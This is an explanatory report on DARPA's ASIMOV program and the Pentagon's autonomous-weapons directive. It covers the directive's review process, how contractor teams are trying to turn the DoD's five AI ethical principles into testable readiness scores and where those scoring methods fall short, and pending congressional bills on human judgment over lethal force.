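# DARPA's ASIMOV program and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons and AI ethics

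## What the directive and the AI ethical principles require

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Defense Department. It aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is for an autonomous weapon and how ready the weapon is to act in it. DARPA's solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), ties the work to two existing Department policies. The five AI ethical principles supply the categories for the benchmark scores, and such weapons have to meet Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons.

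The AI ethical principles take up less than a page and apply to every use of AI in the Department, in combat or out of it. Directive 3000.09 runs to 24 pages, covers only weapons, with or without AI, and assigns duties to named offices. The Department issued the directive in November 2012 and adopted the principles in February 2020. On January 25, 2023, it reissued the directive and required any AI in these weapons to be consistent with the principles. DARPA published the ASIMOV solicitation exactly one year later.

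### The five AI ethical principles

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers whose chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, drafted the principles. After 15 months of consultation with experts in industry, government and universities, and with the public, the board gave its recommendations to Secretary of Defense Mark Esper in October 2019. Esper adopted five principles in a memorandum of February 21, 2020. The press release, the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, defines them in this way:

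- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the Department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" in AI.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, of how developers built it and of how to operate it. Methods, data sources and design documents are transparent and open to audit.
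- Reliable: each AI capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over its whole life.
- Governable: engineers design AI to fulfill its intended function while detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and they provide a way to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

Most of the five principles are duties on people and institutions, not properties of a machine. "Equitable" commits the department to take steps to minimize unintended bias, but doesn't require the steps to succeed. The word "unintended" matters because a target recognizer has to treat a tank differently from a bus. "Traceable" mostly concerns how well staff understand the technology. "Governable" comes closest to something an engineer can build into a weapon, but its definition doesn't specify whether a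 person or the system itself does the disengaging. None of the five sets a threshold, and the amount of judgment and understanding required is only described as "appropriate".

The Department presented the principles as an addition to the law that already bound it, including the Constitution, the law of war and treaties. It left decisions about how to apply them for later. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a memo on implementation in May 2021, and the Department published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022. According to DARPA, the Pathway commits the Department to demonstrating lawful and ethical behavior at every stage of an AI system's life, from design, development and testing to procurement, deployment and use.

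The reissued directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), assigned parts of this work as it applies to weapons. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and the under secretary for research and engineering must together "formulate concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the Pathway. The armed services must use "robust AI", a term the Pathway defines, so that a weapon works in real-world settings and withstands attempts to fool it. Nearly three years after Esper's memo, the Department still had to turn the principles into requirements that could be tested. ASIMOV is a research attempt to do the same. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), a congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that the Department's AI projects do not always closely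 follow its own guidelines.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of weapon. It sets conditions on design, testing and use, and adds an extra layer of approval for some weapons. Many people inside and outside the Department have believed that it does ban some weapons, according to Lawfare. A former official whose office rewrote the policy recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to suspect a secret stockpile of killer robots, while many colleagues thought autonomous weapons were banned.

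The directive classifies a weapon by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated its software is. An autonomous weapon system is one that can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" after someone has switched it on. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can monitor and stop but which can engage targets without that person's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

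The 2023 directive's glossary defines that second boundary narrowly. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. On its own, a semi-autonomous weapon can still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. A "fire and forget" missile stays semi-autonomous as long as its crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on. A weapon's category therefore depends partly on how people use it, so inspecting the hardware alone will not always show which category it belongs to.

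The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines or unexploded ordnance.

### Human judgment, testing and controls

The directive's central clause requires both classes of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define the phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The primer adds that the clause does not require manual control of the weapon, since a commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

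Much of the rest of the directive concerns evidence that the weapon will do what those people expect. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and the weapon must undergo developmental testing, which checks it against its specification, and operational testing, which checks it in realistic use. Together with training and doctrine, this work must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures. It must also give confidence that the weapon will complete engagements within limits of time, place and circumstance that match what the commander and operator intend, and that when it cannot, it will end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Finally, it must give confidence that the weapon is robust enough to minimize the probability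 and consequences of failure.

Failure here includes coding errors, jamming, decoys, lost communications, operator mistakes and situations that nobody foresaw. The glossary defines "minimize" more narrowly, as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It doesn't require reducing risk to its lowest point by never engaging a target. This conflicts with the ASIMOV solicitation, where DARPA describes the directive as a guideline that leaves "no room for error". The directive allows some error and lets officials decide how much is acceptable. A benchmark that follows it therefore has to measure degrees of risk, since one that took the solicitation's phrase literally would fail every weapon.

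An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Testers cannot recognize one from a video of the strike alone, because they also need to know what the commander intended.

For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new input data, and they must look for unanticipated emergent behavior. If the software changes after the initial operational tests, testers must retest the weapon enough to show that its critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

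The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for instance because it clearly shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technologies and data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. This last requirement, added in 2023, is close to a restatement of the traceable principle as a design requirement.

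### Senior review and its exemptions

Every weapon needs a legal review and approval through the Department's ordinary acquisition process. Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations, which includes sending a prototype to war but not to an exercise.

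At the first approval there is only a design and a set of plans to look at, and the directive lists seven things for the officials to verify:

- The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment.
- The weapon will keep to its limits of time and place.
- Its targeting logic and intended use account for risks to non-targets.
- The design minimizes failures.
- Adequate test plans exist.
- Plans exist for keeping any AI consistent with the ethical principles and the Pathway.
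- Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second approval also has seven items and depends on results. Officials must verify that training, doctrine and controls have been shown to allow human judgment in practice, that tests have demonstrated quick reprogramming, that a monitoring regime exists, and that the full legal review is complete. For weapons with AI, they must also verify that the AI's deployment and use will be consistent with the ethical principles. The directive specifies no test or score for verifying this.

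Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against materiel only;
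- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, to materiel.

An exempt weapon still has to pass the ordinary tests and legal review, and acquisition rules must require its program to document why the exemption applies. If a weapon is not exempt, any of the four officials who take part in the two approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

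### An armed drone in the flowchart

The crew of a hypothetical drone with an explosive warhead sends it to search a ten-kilometer square for one hour, looking for a certain model of enemy tank. When the drone finds one, it attacks without asking anyone. The directive includes a one-page flowchart for deciding whether such a weapon needs senior review. If the answer to any of the four screening questions is yes, the weapon doesn't need that review.

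The drone needs senior review because it meets none of the conditions for an exemption. No earlier approval covers it. Its users will not employ it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, because the crew chose a model of tank, which is not a specific target group, and the drone selects the targets. It is not an operator-supervised weapon defending a staffed installation or crewed platform from a sudden or massed attack, or defending uncrewed vehicles, because it hunts tanks and defends nothing. Adding a stop button would not change that. It also carries a warhead, so it is not limited to non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

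If the crew picked out a particular column of tanks before launch, and the drone could attack only that column, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt. It would lose the exemption if it also had a mode for choosing its own targets whenever the enemy jammed its radio link, because the exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode.

The reviewing officials would have to confirm that the drone will break off or get more input from its operator if the hour runs out or it strays from its square. If the link is jammed, it can only break off. They would also need to see how the design and the plan for its use account for objects that only look like tanks, or for a real tank parked beside a clinic. If the officials refuse, the flowchart ends with an instruction not to develop or field the weapon. If they approve, the program continues, and they review the drone again before fielding. If engineers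 later teach it to attack artillery as well, and that takes it substantially outside what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The human-judgment clause and the double approval both date from the directive's first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), but much of the detail around them has since changed.

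| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 pages | 24 pages |
| An autonomous weapon acts without further intervention by | "a human operator" | "an operator" |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| What testing and training provide | They "will ensure" performance | "Sufficient confidence" in performance |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting crewed platforms and installations | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles |
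| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | Must not select new targets | No explicit rule |
| Waiver of the legal review | Ruled out | Not ruled out in the waiver clause |
| AI ethical principles | Not yet in existence | Binding on AI in weapons |

The 2023 directive drops the word "human" in several places, so "human-supervised" weapons, for example, become "operator-supervised" ones. The change is less alarming than it looks, because both versions define an operator as a person and the 2023 text keeps the phrase "human judgment." In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service was still quoting the old wording, "human operator," as the directive's definition.

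The lost-link rule is a more substantial omission. The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets if communications failed. The 2023 definitions cover part of this, because a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when it loses communications has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. However, the directive no longer explicitly tells designers to prevent this behavior. Similarly, the waiver clause no longer explicitly excludes legal review. But the clause applies only to the requirements for senior review, and a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of every weapon the directive covers, so the duty remains, though it is less obvious than before.

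Other changes add scrutiny. The review now also covers risks to non-targets and consistency with the ethical principles. The 2023 text also sets up the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, research, acquisition, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group supports the senior officials in their reviews, and a military service can ask it in advance whether a weapon needs review and what problems are likely to come up.

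The Department played down the revision. Its news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), said that the directive's core "remains unchanged" and attributed the update to advances in technology, a reorganized Department and a changed security environment. The reorganization was a real reason, because one of the under secretaries whose approval the 2012 text required no longer existed, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense found clarifications but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the change was not radical but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The texts support these assessments of how much changed: the structure is the same, but reviewers have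 more to check and somewhat more weapons are exempt from review.

### The record of senior review

Little is public about how the Department applies these requirements. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, quoted by Human Rights Watch, found that no weapon system "is known to have gone through" senior review. This could mean that no weapon had needed the review or that reviews had taken place in secret. When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through the process, a Department official declined to comment on individual systems. Later that year, DefenseScoop (2023) found the Department still quiet about reviews under the new version of the directive. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) described the Department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. A presidential memorandum that month ordered the Department to update it.

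A law passed for fiscal year 2025 requires the secretary of defense to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody outside those committees can identify an approved weapon and see what evidence persuaded three senior officials that its design allowed appropriate human judgment, or that its AI was consistent with the five ethical principles, which don't specify any measurements.

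## How ASIMOV turns the principles into scores

ASIMOV is an attempt to develop measurements for those five principles. In the January 2024 solicitation, DARPA's Strategic Technology Office asked research teams to break each principle down into things a computer can record during a simulated mission, and to combine the records into scores. The program doesn't build weapons or algorithms for controlling them. It doesn't set a formal standard either, although DARPA wanted the research organized so that a later program could. Program manager T. J. Klausutis said "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" when DARPA (2024) announced the contracts that December.

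### From principles to observables

Each principle splits into key attributes, each key attribute into "values, actions, and behaviors", and each of those into observables, which are quantities that testers can read from a test run. For example, one key attribute of the responsible principle is exercising care, and a matching behavior is that the operators and the weapon took due care for the situation. Observables could include whether the weapon checked the target against a no-strike list, how much collateral damage it predicted, and whether it could have moved to another target. DARPA let the teams choose the observables. Its own list of candidates follows the order of the weapon's decisions, from sensing a target to reading the surroundings to deciding whether to engage.

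The final decision alone is poor evidence, since a drone may hold its fire because it detected the clinic beside the tank or because it never detected the tank. To tell these cases apart, testers need test ports, the points in an algorithm where they can read intermediate information as well as the output. The algorithms must therefore be "white box", meaning that testers can inspect their workings, or at least "gray box", meaning that testers can inspect enough of those workings. DARPA suggested that testers might one day tabulate ethical false positives and false negatives, much as engineers now do for image classifiers.

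The solicitation illustrates the breakdown with one example for each principle:

| Principle | Key attribute | Sample behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Exercise care | Operators and the weapon took due care for the scenario |
| Equitable | Minimize bias | Developers took deliberate steps against unintended bias |
| Traceable | Transparent method | Developers used auditable methods, data sources and documents |
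| Reliable | Testing for safety, security and effectiveness | The design provides for disengaging or deactivating a misbehaving system |
| Governable | Fulfill intended function | The design provides for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences |

The reliable row looks like a mistake, since the Department's definitions put disengagement under governable. The equitable and traceable rows are harder to test because they describe what developers did before the test began. A simulated flight can't show whether anyone audited the training data. Testers could measure a related result, such as whether a target recognizer mistakes some groups of civilians for fighters more often than others, but the equitable principle only requires developers to take certain steps. The evidence for both behaviors is in design files and data records. DARPA's request allows for this evidence because it covers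 observables from the whole life of a system, starting with its initial development, but a team that scores only simulated missions will miss it.

### Scenarios, algorithms and readiness levels

ASIMOV organizes its tests around three terms. The Reference is the benchmark for a class of systems, in this case autonomous weapons. An Instance is one scenario measured against the Reference, such as a drone searching a ten-kilometer square for a particular model of tank. An Approach is the algorithm the drone uses in that scenario. DARPA compares the Reference to the parts of the US electrical code that apply to wiring a factory. In that comparison, the Instance is a specific safety problem in the factory, and the Approach is one way of dealing with it.

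The Reference has to measure both how ethically difficult the Instance is and how well the Approach behaves in it. The second measurement means little without the first, because an Approach that behaves well over empty desert may not behave well in a town. Teams can raise the difficulty by adding more forces, cutting communications, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy use deception. Later scenarios may include perfidy, in which fighters falsely claim a protected status, for example by pretending to surrender. DARPA chose lethal autonomous weapons as the test case because it considered them the most demanding one for any ethical benchmark.

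The scores are Autonomy Readiness Levels (ARLs), modeled on the Technology Readiness Level, a scale from the 1970s for rating how mature a technology is. Engineers now use that scale widely in military and civilian work. A weapon gets a separate level for each principle, so it might be at level 5 for responsible and level 8 for equitable. Each team proposes its own number of levels, defines them, and specifies which test ports and scoring method each one needs. DARPA did not ask for a complete set of ARLs.

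The program has two 12-month phases. In the first, the teams build their References and a simulator that can generate synthetic data for cameras, infrared sensors, laser rangefinders and radar. They test these on existing algorithms, because DARPA doesn't pay for new ones. At the end of the phase, they propose thresholds for the lower ARLs, and DARPA selects the best parts of their work for a shared Reference and may drop some teams. The second phase, which DARPA could choose not to fund, adds harder scenarios and thresholds for the higher ARLs. During this phase, the government may also collect real sensor data to compare with the synthetic data.

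A government test team, drawn from DARPA, the armed services and the Department's testing and simulation specialists, supplies some of the scenarios and independently evaluates the References. A separate advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications looks at the simulated scenes and the algorithms' behavior "from a human vantage point". A panel of outside technical people from the open-source community receives interim versions of the References to try at least twice a year.

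### Grading the benchmark

DARPA judges the References on Coverage, Repeatability and Compactness. These metrics apply to the benchmark itself, so it could pass even if a weapon failed every scenario.

Coverage is the share of scenarios and algorithms that the Reference can assess. If a team runs 1,000 scenarios and its Reference measures 800 of them, Coverage is 80%. The target is 80% for the first phase and 95% for the second. DARPA explains "accurately measure" here as "correctly, or without outputting an error", but software can run without an error and still give the wrong answer.

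Repeatability has a similar ambiguity. The formal definition counts how often the Reference returns the "correct level", but the solicitation's example counts only how often the scores agree. In the example, a team runs 50 similar scenarios with minor changes, such as a missing test port or a switch from infrared to radar. If 30 of them get the same scores, Repeatability is 30/50, or 60%, which is below the targets of 68% for the first phase and 95% for the second. By this method, a Reference that gave every weapon level 5 in every scenario would get 100% and be useless. To check correctness, testers need to know the right level independently, and the solicitation doesn't explain how to establish it. If human experts judge the scenarios, the benchmark's accuracy is its agreement with those experts.

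Compactness measures how far a team can trim its Reference. If the full version needs 100 inputs and a reduced one needs only 40, Compactness is 100/40, or 2.5. A shorter list makes testing cheaper, and DARPA left the target for the teams and the military's testers to work out. The reduced version has to keep 90% of the first phase's Coverage, along with the second phase's Repeatability. A team that had just reached 80% Coverage in the first phase would therefore need to keep 72%, although the second phase's Coverage target is 95%. The choice of which inputs to remove also matters, because one that detects surrender may look expendable if it affects very few scenarios, yet be essential in those.

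### The seven contractors

DARPA awarded seven contracts, to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Kitware, a software company, said its contract was worth $3.9 million (Kitware, 2024). CoVar, which develops AI for the Department, received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

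Some philosophers who had applied for the money were unimpressed by the list. A member of one rejected team told The New Republic that it was "kind of an Onion headline" for Raytheon, now part of RTX, to receive a grant to work out the ethics of the AI weapons it will make. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replied that contractors decide the ethical terms for their weapons anyway. RTX and Lockheed Martin do have a conflict of interest, since they could end up selling weapons that are graded by a benchmark derived from their own. The government test team is the program's main protection against this conflict.

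DARPA said in its solicitation that it expected to make several awards and narrow the field later. The solicitation therefore doesn't support The New Republic's suggestion that dividing the money into small awards might mean DARPA's leaders consider the research a dead end.

### REBAR and the search drone

The most complete published benchmark comes from Kitware, the University of Pennsylvania, the simulation company Duality and other partners. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) credits DARPA with funding but doesn't name ASIMOV. It is still clearly linked to the program, because it uses ARLs and one of its authors, Arslan Basharat, leads Kitware's ASIMOV project.

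REBAR breaks the five principles into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviors and 135 observables, and one item can count toward several items at higher levels. A user describes a mission and a scene in ordinary English, and a language model turns the description into simulator instructions. Other software then varies details such as the weather or the number of bystanders, and can produce tens of thousands of versions of the scene. The algorithm being tested flies the missions, and REBAR scores the logs.

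Each observable has a table of "key factors" that set its difficulty on a scale up to 100. For recognizing vehicles from the air, the sample factors are the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. A run is rated by its easiest factor, so if light rain rates 20 and everything else rates higher, the run counts as 20. Diller and colleagues reason that success can only certify a system up to the lowest difficulty it faced. This limits the credit a system gets, but it can make hard runs look easy. For example, a flight through the thickest fog on the scale would still rate 10 if no rain was falling. All four sample factors also affect how well the drone can see rather than how difficult its moral decisions are. However, REBAR lets testers replace the drone's vision with perfect information from the simulator, so that they can examine its reasoning separately.

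For their demonstration, Diller and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm that sends a quadrotor drone to find and report military assets, such as a mobile radar. They tested it in 215 configurations across 12 levels of difficulty, varying the direction of approach, the concealment of targets, and the density and proximity of civilians. The drone was good at recognizing objects, classifying civilians and enemies, and completing its mission. But its confidence score for refraining from marking targets near bystanders was low, even at low difficulty. Diller and colleagues conclude that the drone should not operate where bystanders are likely.

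DARPA was hoping for this sort of result. The drone failed because it did not take civilians into account when deciding what to mark, even though it could recognize them. It would have passed an ordinary test of mission success. However, it is easy to find failures in a basic search-and-report program, and the published scores cover only five of the 43 key attributes. Low difficulty also guarantees only that one factor was mild, so other conditions may have been hard.

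"Confidence" in REBAR means the share of observables that the system passed, and has little to do with how sure anyone is of the score. The score itself reflects the difficulty of what the system passed, with a small adjustment of up to four points for doing better or worse than the threshold. At every step up from the observables, REBAR takes the lowest score among the items below and leaves out the failures. Diller and colleagues show the effect with three observables and two runs:

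| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Observable 1, difficulty 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Observable 2, difficulty 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Observable 3, difficulty 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Behavior 1, from observables 1 and 2 | 30 | 80 |
| Behavior 2, from observable 3 | 50 | 50 |
| Score for the key attribute | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 67% |

In the first run, the lowest passing score is 30. In the second, the system fails the easiest observable, which removes the 30 and leaves 50 as the lowest passing score. Its score therefore rises by 20 points even though it performed worse. Averaged over both runs, its ARL is 40 with 83% confidence. A system that passed everything in both runs would have got an ARL of 30 with 100% confidence.

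Either number can mislead on its own, and a procurement rule that required "ARL 40 or higher" would favor the worse system here. The confidence figure also depends on which items are counted. The example counts all three observables, of which the system passed two. The paper's general formula counts only the items directly below the one being scored. Since both behaviors still have a score in the second run, that formula would give the key attribute 100% confidence, and the failure would no longer show at that level. Anyone adopting REBAR would have to choose between the two calculations.

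Diller and colleagues acknowledge that breaking down the principles takes a lot of work from people who know both robotics and the military task. They also point out that a simulation can't measure how reliable a hardware kill switch is, or how well a machine withstands physical tampering. The kill switch limitation is a problem for the governable principle, because a simulated drone that obeys every stop command provides no evidence that the switch on the real one works.

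### Lockheed Martin's legal floor

Lockheed Martin's researchers, working with Georgia Tech and Penn State, have proposed a different kind of score. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues start with the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so they divide it into claims about the five principles, and then divide those into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The result, which they call an Ethics Knowledge Graph, adapts the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for its purpose.

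The final ARLs are based on the difficulty of the mission, the "ethical capability" of the weapon, and the weapon's behavior in the simulation. The first two are known before any simulation starts. Ethical capability depends partly on records of how engineers designed and tested the weapon, so the scores can take into account evidence that the equitable and traceable principles need and that a simulated flight can't provide.

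The score for each principle is a number, sometimes followed by a letter. A 0 means that the proposed use of the weapon is illegal. A 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, as defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that. The letters stand for ethical abilities beyond what the law requires:

- A: deliberately reducing harm to civilians, even at some cost to the mission or one's own side;
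- B: acting with honor;
- C: assurance about jus ad bellum, the justice of going to war in the first place;
- D: reasoning about context, to help soldiers with difficult choices.

The letters are only labels, so an A is no better than a D. C is a strange requirement for a weapon. It may be a mistake, because the paper focuses more on justice after a war, including whether an attack wins or loses the population's "hearts and minds".

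In one example of the method, a drone may attack enemy convoys inside set zones. It finds a convoy with a hospital nearby to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. To be lawful, an attack must be proportionate as well as aimed at the right target in the right zone. If the attack is lawful, the letters leave room to ask whether the drone could have done more to spare the people nearby.

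The legal floor is the design's main advantage over REBAR, where a failure lowers the confidence figure and can raise the score. A commander can tell what a 0 means, but scores above 1 are less clear because Arkin and colleagues don't explain what it would mean for a weapon to be 20% better than legally compliant. They describe this as an initial scoring system and report no test results for it.

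### The other teams

CoVar's benchmark is called GEARS, for Gauging Ethical Autonomous Reliable Systems. According to CoVar (2024), it represents a scenario and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts that both people and software can read, and derives "ethical challenge ratings" from them. The company calls this "a new mathematics of ethics". CoVar uses Duality's Falcon simulator, which can build scenes from the graphs, according to Duality AI (2025). Kitware's team also uses Falcon, so any flaw in how the simulator models the world could affect two of the seven benchmarks.

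Saab is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on RESPECT, a framework in which a language model helps to generate scenarios that put a system under growing ethical strain. Leaders of that project also helped to write *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), which again acknowledges DARPA funding without mentioning ASIMOV. SEED-SET is a method for choosing which scenarios to test when each test is expensive. One statistical model learns how a scenario affects measurable outcomes, such as fire damage, and a second learns which outcomes the people concerned prefer. The method then looks for scenarios that would improve either model or that rank highly on the preferences learned so far.

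Because people tire of comparing hundreds of scenarios, a language model does it for them. It reads a written description of someone's priorities and picks between two outcomes at a time. In trials on power grids and a simulated firefighting drone, SEED-SET found up to twice as many of the most relevant test cases as rival methods. However, Parashar and colleagues checked its choices against formulas they had written to match the instructions given to the language model. The trials therefore show that the method can find what someone has asked for, but not whether actual stakeholders would agree with its choices. The researchers still need to run a user study, according to MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*. The method also needs a complete list of measurable outcomes in advance, which is hard to provide in a war.

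The University of New South Wales (UNSW) leads a project with Arizona State University called "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker heads the team, which includes engineers, lawyers and psychologists, according to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), a related paper from UNSW, found that changing how testers weight two attributes can reverse which of two scenarios ranks higher.

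RTX and Systems & Technology Research appear to have published no results from the program. The closest thing is a remark that Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, made to The New Republic. She said that a machine would have to recognize that it could have acted differently before it could consider whether it should, and that the computation this takes grows very quickly. The reason for the lack of results may be that DARPA, in its solicitation, expected to require contractors to get its permission before publishing anything, because the research might reveal how military systems perform. Eleven months later, however, DARPA promised that the work would be public and said it intended to make the eventual tools available to everyone.

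## Whether the scores help to show appropriate human judgment

ASIMOV's scores describe how a machine behaves, while the central clause of Directive 3000.09 concerns the judgment of commanders and operators. Whether the scores can help show that a weapon meets this clause depends on what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means in it.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

In its 2018 paper for the UN talks on conventional weapons, the US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term. In the US view, a person doesn't have to approve each strike. For a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile, an officer's decision to switch it on might be enough. The crew of the tank-hunting drone exercises judgment when it chooses which square to search, how long to search and which model of tank to look for. Most of the human judgment in such an attack comes before launch, and its quality depends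 on how well the crew can predict what the drone will do.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic object that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate. Human Rights Watch adds that it is also unclear who decides. That is only partly right, because three named officials decide for weapons that undergo senior review. But the directive gives them no criterion, and some weapons are exempt from the review.

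The two groups would prefer the Department to use the word "control", which they take to cover both the mental judgment and the physical act of preventing harm. Many governments want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" over these weapons. The United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control", and the 2023 directive drops several uses of it. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon official told civil society groups that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

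The difference between human control and human judgment matters for ASIMOV because control is much easier to test. A simulator can show whether a drone breaks off when someone orders it to, but not whether the person who gave the order, or who watched without giving it, judged the situation well.

### Congress tries to fill in the phrase

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense authorization bill that keeps the directive's phrase and adds some content to it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and a weapon would have to:

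- allow human operators to supervise it;
- include ways to intervene or end an engagement;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of its target-selection data and logic;
- operate in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Department policy.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would also bar using autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

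Engineers can build most of these features and testers can check them, so the list is more useful than the bare phrase. However, the list describes what a weapon must allow people to do, and doesn't specify how much of it they must actually do. A drone could have a live feed, a stop button and a complete log while its operator was busy with thirty other drones.

The committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). That bill tries to define two levels of human judgment for weapons. Level 1 applies when a failure of the weapon would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 when the risk would be moderate to high. The definition ranks weapons by danger and doesn't specify how much human judgment either level requires.

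The Coons-Reed bill also has an exemption that could give ASIMOV's scores a direct legal use. A weapon that no operator continuously monitors could be exempt from the bill's requirements if the secretary of defense found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any of them could object within 30 days. ASIMOV's scores alone would not allow a fair comparison, because ASIMOV tests algorithms and the comparison would also have to include the human supervisor, who may catch the supervised weapon's mistakes or add new ones.

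Even with the exemption, the bill would still separately ban lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The drafters therefore seem to accept that people can exercise enough judgment over a weapon's use even when nobody is watching it. The US government took a similar position at the UN talks in 2018.

Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs proposed a more direct rule in July. Their bipartisan House bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. The bill would exempt missile defense. Because of the "or", oversight alone would satisfy the rule, and that term is nearly as vague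 as "appropriate".

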